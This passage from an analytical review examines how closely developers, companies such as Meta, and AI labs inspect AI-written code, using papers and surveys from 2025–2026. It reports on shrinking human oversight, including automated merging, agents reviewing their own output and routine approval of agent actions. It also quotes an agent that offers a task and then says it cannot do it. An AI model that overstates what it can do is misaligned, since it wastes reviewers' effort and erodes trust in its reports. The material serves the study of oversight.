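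All these comparisons are becoming harder to make. Agarwal and colleagues identify an agent's work by clues such as the submitting account or the branch name. If someone submits an agent's code under their own name, it counts as human-written, so by 2026 the "human" category must contain a good deal of AI code.

### What reviewers write about agents' code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. They report that people exchange 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code.

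Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agents' code averaged 11.8% more, or about 1.97. That is about one additional comment in every five conversations, which is weak evidence of extra scrutiny. The figure for agents' code also comes from only 6,519 of the 278,790 conversations, because in most of the rest people or AI tools were reviewing code written by people.

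The count includes the agent's replies. In one example from the paper, a reviewer asks an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent says it will, then says it can't create pull requests, and the exchange runs to 16 turns. The reviewer ends by wishing the agent would say so "*before* you offer to do something that you cannot do". The exchange made extra work for the reviewer, but little of that work was inspection.

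When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for agents' code. On agents' code, 33% of comments proposed a change without asking a question or naming a weakness, compared with 12% on human code. Reviewers seem to tell agents what to change where they would ask a colleague for reasons. This saves time, but asking for reasons is one way reviewers find out that the author misunderstood the task.

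None of this shows how often people review agents' code, because the dataset contains only conversations and omits pull requests that everyone ignored.

### A company that set out to double its output

Public projects are a poor guide to companies, which can require reviews and order their staff to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with AI's help. The study uses company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

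The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. By then it had labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. also separated human reviews with written comments from silent approvals. Reviews with comments fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

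People seem to have kept up their usual amount of close reviewing and approved most of the additional changes without comment. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the amount of commenting per person stayed nearly the same. The median reviewer likewise completed about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and their share of the total grew from 11% to 32%.

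This also gives some idea of how many reviews the counts from public projects could be missing. By Duma's rule, which requires a comment, people at this company reviewed about a fifth of the pull requests. If approvals also count, they reviewed two-thirds.

Human review did not decline more for AI-written code than for other code. When He and colleagues compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, a person was just as likely to review either kind. The AI-labeled ones got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. So total volume explains the decline better than special trust in AI does.

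The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people had caught before, or perhaps people had not been catching much. But He and colleagues say that counting reverts misses some defects and incidents, and a vulnerability like the `/safedir` one can sit in working code for years before anyone has a reason to undo the change.

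### Meta's backlog

Meta has faced a similar problem on a far larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines of code per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes over 80% of that increase to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper doesn't give the figures. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

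Meta's answer was to stop asking people to review some of them. It built a system called RADAR, which decides which changes can go in without a human reviewer. Each change has to pass several stages:

- The source must qualify. For one of Meta's own agents, each type of task needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts.
- A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only the changes it ranks as safest go on. For the most trusted agent tasks, that is the safest half.
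- A language model reads the diff. It has to classify everything in it as a safe kind of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
- Automatic checks have to succeed.

If a bot's change passes, it is merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The system is stricter with changes by human authors, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. Authors can merge a qualifying change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets further criteria, nobody has to review it.

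By the time of the paper RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and on its busiest days it handled 25,000. Meta reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. That is reassuring, but RADAR picks out the changes that look least likely to cause trouble, so they ought to have done better than the rest whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues did not randomly assign similar changes to RADAR and to people, which would show what the human reviewers would have added. (They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since nothing can fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean that changes finished 3.3 times as fast.)

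Meta openly chose to merge some code changes without requiring a person to inspect them, and it has now merged several hundred thousand this way.

### How much time is left for each line

By Meta's figures, the average change has 2.06 times as many lines as a year earlier, and each developer makes 1.51 times as many changes. Each developer therefore produces roughly 3.1 times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). If people spend the same number of hours on review, each line gets about a third of the time it used to get.

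*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour, or one line every 18 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer reads 1,000 lines in five hours a week. If 3,100 lines arrive each week instead, the reviewer either spends fifteen and a half hours on them or stays within five hours by reading 620 lines an hour, at under six seconds a line.

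The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

- *The two figures describe the same changes.* Meta reports the first per change that a person merged and the second per developer, and doesn't say how closely the two sets match. The 105.9% also has to be growth in the average. If it is growth in the median, total lines may have risen by more or less.
- *Review hours are fixed.* In He's company they probably weren't, since more people became reviewers. But the number of reviewers rose by only half while the number of pull requests roughly tripled.
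- *Every line needs the same care.* A long list of similar test cases is quicker to read than a short piece of security code.
- *People must read everything.* RADAR exists so that they don't have to, and each change it merges leaves more time for the others.
- *People used to read at a careful pace.* If they were already skimming, they had less to lose.

The last of these matters most for interpreting the result. The calculation shows how the time available per line has changed, but not how well people used that time before.

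Evidence from other companies suggests that Meta's growth is high but not extraordinary. In He's company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 (74%). DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the median in over 400 organizations rose from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is 64%, so "nearly doubled" overstates it. DX sells tools for measuring developers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about such numbers, and its customers may not be typical. Still, its line counts come from the organizations' own systems, whereas its figure for the share of AI-written code (52%) comes from developers' estimates. Combining DX's 64% with Meta's 51% would leave about 40% of the former time per line instead of a third.

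He's data also allow an estimate of the hours needed for review. In early 2025, an active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month, with a median of 35 lines. Multiplying these gives about 740 lines, which would take under four hours to review at 200 lines an hour. In April 2026, an active developer opened 44.3 pull requests with a median of 61 lines, or about 2,700 lines, which would take thirteen and a half hours. The true totals are probably higher, because a few very large changes can contain much of the code and the median doesn't reflect their size.

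Houck, who writes for DX, cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or about eleven hours in a 160-hour month. On these rough numbers, careful review of everything used to take about a third of that time and now takes more than the full eleven hours. This fits with the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), in which 62% of 911 respondents agreed that they had found it difficult to keep up in the previous six weeks.

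#### Whether the extra lines are easier to check

Some evidence from Google suggests that AI-written code is less clean than human-written code, so reviewing it faster may not be safe. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million changes at a large company from April 2025 to April 2026. The researchers' tools recorded the source of each piece of code as it was written, so they didn't have to guess later. The AI-written share of new code rose from 29% to 69% over that year.

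In C++, the median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human-written change had 33. Reviewers left 1.39 times as many comments on the AI-written changes and 1.92 times as many blocking threads (objections the author has to settle before merging). AI-written changes also took 1.19 times as long to merge.

These ratios don't adjust for size, and the AI-written changes were about 2.7 times as long. If the medians are a fair guide, reviewers left about half as many comments per line. Either there was less to object to in each line, or people read long changes less closely. The other results don't show which. Automated tools flagged more of some problems in AI-written code, such as needless copying of data, and fewer of others. AI-written changes broke the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but the company reverted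 them slightly less often.

### Who reads the code at the AI laboratories

The companies that make language models use them more heavily than almost anyone, so their code review today may resemble other companies' in a year or two. They have also become noticeably franker about it during 2026.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a product that uses a team of AI agents to review pull requests. It says that each Anthropic engineer was producing three times as much code as a year before, and that review had become a bottleneck. Before the company began using the tool, 16% of its pull requests got substantive review comments, compared with 54% afterward. Anthropic was selling the tool and had reason to describe the problem vividly, but it had no reason to make its own reviewers look worse than they were. The 16% is lower than the 21% at He's company at the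 end of its push to double output, although the two companies may define "substantive" differently.

The rise to 54% doesn't show that people read more, because the tool wrote the added comments. Anthropic said the tool would not approve pull requests, which is "still a human call", but a person who approves a change may have read the diff or only the tool's list of bugs.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects later statements that go further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers there were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff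 had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another produced. Roon described this as recent and said that one or one and a half model generations earlier "people were reading the code".

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which an organization adopts AI, and he placed Anthropic on the third and moving towards the fourth. On the third step, as Bodkin and colleagues summarize it, automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents are the safeguards, and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents. In a company report on the automation of its research, one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

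These remarks come from a few people, some of them on social media, where people often exaggerate. Bodkin and colleagues also chose them to support a proposal that independent auditors should question staff about work they are responsible for and halt the work if nobody can explain it. Engineers on a payments system or a security tool may well read much more of their code than a researcher running experiments does. Still, the speakers have no obvious motive to exaggerate how little they read, and their accounts agree.

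The laboratories publish statistics on automation, but not on how much of the code people read. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. The definition of leading requires a person to supervise the work, correct its course and approve the result, but not to understand it. Anthropic and OpenAI also track how often people step in while an agent is working, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, stepping in doesn't show that a person understood the code.

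Bodkin and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in the public records of leading open-source AI projects. Up to June 2026, the projects' code output rose and the number of human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower for code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Like Duma's measure, this one can't detect a reviewer who reads carefully and has nothing to say. Comments per line would also fall if the code were getting better.

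## Surveys and interviews with developers

Records can't show whether a reviewer who left no comments read the code, so researchers have also asked developers directly. In 2025 and 2026, universities and companies surveyed about two thousand developers on how they check AI-written code, and researchers interviewed about thirty more at length. Most describe themselves as careful, though how much this tells us depends a good deal on how the question was worded.

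### Always, usually and never

The most quoted figures, two of which often appear together, come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), for which the company surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025. In that pair, 96% of developers said they do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

Sonar asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". In response, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed. Sonar's headline counts only the 48%. It is unclear what people mean when they somewhat agree that they always do something, but presumably most of them usually check. For example, a programmer who reads everything except one-word fixes to comments could honestly choose "somewhat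 agree".

The 96% who don't fully trust AI code are everyone except the 4% who completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". They include people who somewhat agreed. Many careful programmers wouldn't completely agree with that statement about their own code.

Only 14% of the developers surveyed disagreed with the statement that they always check AI output, and someone who checks nine changes out of ten could have been among them. The newsletter article *96% Engineers Don't Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* leaves out the word "always", so a reader would conclude that about half of developers never check.

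"Check" is just as vague. A user who ran the bird-strike program, saw geese at the top and committed the code could completely agree with Sonar's statement without reading any of it. Sonar also reports the result for all 1,149 respondents, although 15% of them manage developers and write no code themselves.

Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, and its report ends with a chapter on why companies need the tool. Sonar says in that chapter that developers without SonarQube were 80% more likely to report that AI had led to more outages, apparently 7% against 4%. I see no reason to doubt the survey's raw answers, but a company that sells checking benefits from a wide gap between how much developers distrust AI code and how much they check it, and reporting 48% instead of 75% widens that gap. Other results in the report suggest less neglect. Among respondents, 95% put at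 least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 38% found AI code more work to review than a colleague's, while 27% found it less work.

People described themselves as cautious with AI code before agents became common. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) surveyed 105 people between May and July 2024, about half of whom did not call themselves professional developers. Of the respondents, 61% said they were more cautious about putting AI code into use than their own, and 44% said they spent more time on security reviews of AI code, while 20% disagreed.

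### What users of coding agents check

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues surveyed people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026, so their figures are much more current. They recruited through LinkedIn, other social media, and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could earn $6, which attracted many junk submissions. Of 583 submissions, the researchers discarded 122 that were incomplete, were duplicates, or failed a check. They then removed 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes (the survey was meant to take 20 to 30) and, after reading the suspicious ones by hand, another seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

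The final sample was 203 people, half of whom used agents every day. Asked how they review an agent's code, 63% said they compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff, and 53% focus on understanding the approach. Another 38% said they rely on automated tests, 21% on another developer, and 12% on another AI tool. On a separate question, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code.

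At the same time, 140 people (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce. Since 105 people said they review carefully, at least 42 must have given both answers. They may review carefully without reading every line, for example by reading the parts that matter most, or they may read every line and be falling behind.

Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This answer is more revealing than the 52%, because people don't like to admit it. Respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to agree (a weak correlation of 0.24), as were those who felt more pressure to keep up with others. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency would predict the link with monitoring demands.

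#### Approving what the agent does

Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approve an agent's actions without close review. They listed seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands, changing production settings, and reading files that contain passwords. The share who approved without close review often or very often ranged from 21% for actions involving secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for those involving the internet and other outside services. Overall, 64% did so for at least one of the seven kinds.

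People who carefully review most or all of the code were almost as likely as everyone else to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). With about 100 people in each group, the survey is too small to rule out a real difference. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers' odds of often approving actions this way might be less than half everyone else's, or somewhat higher.

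The "at least one of seven" threshold is also low, so the 61% includes someone who approves every request to look up documentation on the web without much thought but studies every other request. The researchers acknowledge that approving a familiar or low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. They did not ask whether people had told the agent to stop asking about certain commands, and Anthropic made an automated check the default for many new Claude Code sessions while the survey was running. Since 79% of respondents used Claude Code, some of them may have been describing approvals that a classifier now makes for them.

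Inspecting diffs, however, was associated with more careful approval of four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to look at. Alternatively, people who open diffs may just be more careful.

### Knowing the risks and approving anyway

Wu and colleagues asked respondents whether they knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of worrying practices such as agents writing passwords into code. Surprisingly, 70% of the 147 who knew of at least one often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none.

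The survey asked everyone only once, so it shows that hearing about incidents and being careless go together, but not that either causes the other. Hearing about incidents might make people careless because nothing bad has happened to them yet, but there could be several other ordinary explanations.

A developer who runs agents all day and sees fifty permission requests will probably hear more about incidents, and also click through more requests without reading them, than one who uses an agent for an hour and sees three. Heavy use could therefore link the two even if hearing about incidents doesn't make developers less careful. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, and the odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. But half the sample were daily users, a category that includes both of these developers, so the adjustment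 probably removes only part of the problem.

The influence could also run the other way, because someone who approves everything is more likely to cause an incident and so learn about one. Or both answers could reflect a tendency to tick boxes, since respondents saw lists of incidents and lists of actions. Excluding the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven actions made no difference, but this rules out only the most obvious form of that tendency.

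Testing whether knowledge of incidents changes behavior would require telling a randomly chosen half of a group about one and then watching how the whole group handles the same requests, which nobody in this literature seems to have done. The survey still indicates that neither awareness of incidents nor working on something dangerous reliably comes with careful approval. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more casual approval than the others for six of the seven kinds of action.

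### The same questions about people and AI

Surveys that ask only about AI code do not show whether people treat it differently from a colleague's code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues therefore asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries each question twice, once about pull requests by human developers and once about pull requests written mainly by AI.

Most respondents trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving one. Another 28% said they required about the same amount, and 11% said they required less.

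| Answer | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Part remains unverified: block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Part remains unverified: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Part remains unverified: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

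For the last three rows, respondents imagined that they had run out of time to verify part of a change but that it was probably not wrong. A reviewer of Perry's path function could be in the same position, since the function looks right and passes the obvious tests. More than twice as many people said they would block such a change if an AI had written it.

The second and third rows matter more for inspection. More than half of the respondents said that reasoning through the critical cases convinces them about AI code, and a reader would have to do something similar to think of a path with two dots in it. Tests convince fewer of them, even though 65% run or inspect the tests for AI code, against 52% for human code. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. A test can help a reviewer explore what a program does without establishing whether the program is correct.

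But respondents did not report checking AI code more overall. On average, they selected 2.90 ways of verifying complicated logic in AI code and 3.03 in human code. For AI code, they reported relying less on the author's explanation and more on running, testing and rewriting the code. They ranked activities by the time they take but did not report the time itself, so the survey can't show whether they spend more minutes per line on AI code.

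The design probably exaggerates the contrast, because the two versions of each question appeared on the same page, with the human one always first. Someone who has just said that tests are enough for a colleague's code might well feel that a different answer is expected when the same question is asked about AI. About half the respondents nevertheless gave the same answer to both versions of the question about sufficient evidence, so not all of them were changing their answers to fit that expectation.

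Respondents also answer with imagined pull requests in mind. In their experience, a typical AI pull request may be large and come from a stranger who can't explain it, which affects their answers. An experiment that changes only the label removes those differences, which may be why Singh and colleagues found that the label made no clear difference to what reviewers accepted. Similarly, at the company that doubled its output, AI-labeled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author. Respondents may be right that they are stricter with the AI code they usually see, but the reason may be these other differences rather than the fact that an AI wrote it.

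*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently the same people, so it shouldn't count as separate support. It adds that reviewers first decide whether an AI pull request is worth reviewing at all. They look for a limited scope, a reason for the change, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code later. A reviewer who rejects a sprawling change unread has controlled what gets merged without inspecting the code.

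### Agents that review their own code

In November 2026, LeadDev, which runs conferences and a website for engineering managers, published a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports the main results for the news site VentureBeat in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*.

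Kerner's headline figure is the 47% of respondents who said that their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood the request when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing the code, or when writing its own tests. Sun and colleagues found, however, that agents do catch some of their own mistakes. Agent review also doesn't always replace human review, since 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI code before it is merged.

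Developers can review code manually and still have a fairly thin understanding of it. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Like Sonar's 96%, this figure counts only the top of a scale and leaves out people who are fairly confident. A more informative result is that, when reviewing AI code, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. The 11% are not inspecting the code, and the 58% are a borderline case. A reviewer could easily understand the intent of the path function and still miss the flaw, which is in a detail.

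Only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. When an AI review tool flags a problem, 74% always or usually have a person verify it. This can catch false alarms, but not faults the tool missed.

CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up with code review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review, much as low-risk changes do under Meta's RADAR system. Kerner doesn't give the wording of the survey questions. Some respondents are managers, who may give higher estimates than their engineers would of how much code the engineers read.

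### Professionals who supervise closely

Some developers read all the code that models write for them, and two studies from the second half of 2025 describe how they work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals with three to 25 years' experience work with agents on tasks of their own choosing for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers.

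Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. They and most of the others kept the changes small enough to review. Across all 13, the median number of steps per request was 1.8. Two people had plans of about 70 steps, but they never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Of the nine who reviewed everything, four corrected mistakes by hand and five told the agent to correct them. The sessions of those five would probably count as "vibe coding" in the Stanford data.

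The nine were working in areas they knew well, though the paper is inconsistent about one of them. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the running program, and intervened on matters they could judge. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The thirteenth did the coding himself and used the agent to explain the project to him.

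These people read the code when they already knew how to write it, and relied on the program's behavior when they didn't. With numbers this small the pattern could be chance, but it would be worrying if it held. A programmer who has never handled file paths is the most likely to accept the flawed check and, on this evidence, the least likely to study it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer did so partly because other teams make decisions in meetings that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works, and not knowing would be very awkward. Another participant reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's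 when adding to an existing system.

The same people relax when less depends on the code. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. That participant later tried to make a tiny change to some agent-written code, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the code was organized.

Reviewing is also repetitive. If a developer asks for a correction, the agent may alter other parts of the program too, so the developer has to review the whole change again. The interviewees had developed shortcuts to cope. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. These are experienced, well-resourced developers who take oversight seriously, and the researchers describe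 them as aiming for efficient rather than perfect checking.

The interviewees say they check more carefully when the stakes are higher. In Wu's survey, respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%, so personal habit seems to matter far more than the type of task. These results don't quite contradict the interviews, because an activity such as testing can be trivial in one project and critical in another, and neither kind of difference accounts for the remaining 70% or so of the variation. But the casual approvals reported by people who work on safety-critical systems suggest that habits don't always adjust to the stakes.

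### How far to believe the answers

Surveys that ask about careful review get quite different answers depending on what counts as careful and who does the counting.

| Source | What people claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Completely agree that they always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | Carefully review most or all of an agent's code | 52% |
| Becker and colleagues | Typically read every line of AI code they use | 75% |
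| Kerner, on LeadDev's survey | Developers manually review most or all AI code before it is merged | 82% |

The 82% is the only figure based on what people said about developers in general rather than about themselves. The 75% comes from 16 maintainers of demanding open-source projects. Averaging these figures or reading a trend into them would be a mistake.

The surveys agree more on the difficulties of reviewing AI-written code. In Sonar's survey, 61% said that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 51% of Wu's respondents found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Rahman's respondents described the same problem in their own words. The other common complaint is a lack of capacity for review. Besides the 69% in Wu's survey, 45% of LeadDev's respondents named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The complaints about capacity are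 probably well founded, because they fit the company records, in which each reviewer's share of the work roughly doubled.

Developers' claims that they check code carefully fit the records less well. Khojah's participants' accounts of their own thoroughness often didn't match their eye movements. At the company that doubled its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and given the volume, they are unlikely to have had time to read all of those carefully.

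Nobody has surveyed a group of developers about their habits and then compared each person's answers with that person's own records. The gap between claims and behavior could therefore partly reflect differences between the people surveyed and the people observed. The observations by Huang and colleagues come closest to this comparison, and their participants did behave carefully, although they knew that two researchers were watching.

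People usually have more reason to overstate their diligence than to understate it, so I would give more weight to their admissions. Half of Wu's respondents said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, and most of LeadDev's said they miss some of the details. The true shares may be higher. However, people also tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated Wu's figure because the item asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement. Rahman and colleagues avoided that format for this reason.

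The samples also lean towards people who care about the subject. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, and 249 responded. Rahman and colleagues paid nobody, so their respondents were people willing to spend time on a questionnaire about code review for free. Wu and colleagues had to remove hurried and inattentive responses to get rid of fraud, but if anyone skims surveys the way they skim diffs, the screening removed them as well. (The results were similar among the Prolific participants, none of whom were removed for speed, which is some reassurance.)

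Some groups are almost entirely missing from these studies. Wu's survey covered only current users, so it left out developers who tried agents and gave up, perhaps because checking the code took too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble recruiting outside Microsoft because confidentiality agreements made other companies' developers reluctant to talk. Of the 112 people in the two parts of Huang's study, two identified as women. None of the surveys singles out the staff of AI laboratories, some of whom say publicly that they barely look at code anymore. Nearly all the respondents write, review or manage software for a living, so they tell us little about people who build programs by prompting and can't read the code.

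## Incidents and users who cannot read code

Most people in the studies so far could have read the code if they had chosen to. Someone who doesn't know JavaScript could open the bird-strike program and not know what happens to the blanks. For that person, readable code is hardly easier to inspect than a neural network's weights. They can instead look at the answer, read an explanation in ordinary language, ask the model whether it made a mistake, or find a programmer.

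### How many builders are not programmers

The best figures come from companies that sell the tools, and they vary a lot between tools. Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build web apps by describing them, reports that 80% of its builders are non-technical, according to The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*. Projects built on Lovable get 720 million visits a month. Nobody has audited these figures, and Lovable benefits from reporting a high share of non-technical builders because its pitch is that people no longer need to code.

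Codex began as a tool for programmers, and its share of non-developers is much lower. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users, about 20% of them "knowledge workers" rather than developers. That group, around a million people, was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which also uses OpenAI's data, found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Many of the newcomers want a report or a spreadsheet, so they may not realize there is any code to check.

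Neither percentage measures the share of people who can't read code, because a marketing manager who writes database queries might count as non-technical, and a professional developer may not know the language an agent chose.

### What they check instead

Researchers know less about users who cannot read code than about programmers. *Vibe coding* (2025), an analysis of recorded sessions, found that programming expertise is essential to vibe coding well, but none of the videos showed a non-programmer.

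Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, whom they define as people who build software by prompting and judge it mainly by running it. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it. The only respondents who said they never do were untrained. The typical untrained respondent agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code, while the typical novice was neutral and the typical professional disagreed.

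The three groups were about equally likely, though, to call the code fragile or to say that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that more people know about the risks than can act on them. They offer this as a hypothesis because they asked people about their habits and didn't observe them. Their earlier review of 101 blogs, forums and reports, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), calls people who can build software but can't debug it "vulnerable developers".

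The typical untrained respondent also agreed with the statement "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it". Someone who can't read the code probably couldn't review it, but the statement also covers testing, so they could agree with it after trying the app a few times.

The groups are also not clearly separate. Just over half of the "non-developers" said they did some coding without AI, and of 96 people who classified themselves twice, four weeks apart, a quarter changed group. After Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people used AI tools and coded on their own, group membership no longer predicted how often they checked. The amount of coding people did on their own did predict it, which fits Perry's finding that participants without security experience copied more of the assistant's suggestions.

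#### Reading an explanation

One remedy is to have the model explain its code in plain English. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested this with ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. They were shown eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company. A model had written and run the code, but participants saw only a description of its methods and results.

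Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants skeptical. They put a highlighted note on every task warning that the AI often makes mistakes, had participants restate its method in their own words, and paid the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of $8. They also corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, which nobody does for ordinary users.

Participants still caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some serious ones. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another task, the model explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of these marketing people did not question the explanation. When the model kept its advertising plan within the range of spending the company had already tried, nobody asked what would happen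 if the company spent more.

So a lack of technical knowledge was only part of the trouble. Participants spotted technical problems, but they were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one, as in the security experiments. Some of their objections were mistaken. One manager wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into numbered steps. Eight of nine people then caught the price flaw. When the researchers added two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four of the other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help. With nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the model, Llama 3.1, is old. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but a user who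 misses half of the mistakes in a set of eight analyses may do no better when there is one mistake in a hundred analyses.

#### Looking at the result

People who make maps or websites can at least see what the program produces. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people, mostly data journalists, make maps with three tools: GitHub Copilot running on GPT-5, a map editor with menus, and the same editor with a language model added. Whichever tool they used, participants judged correctness mainly by looking at the map.

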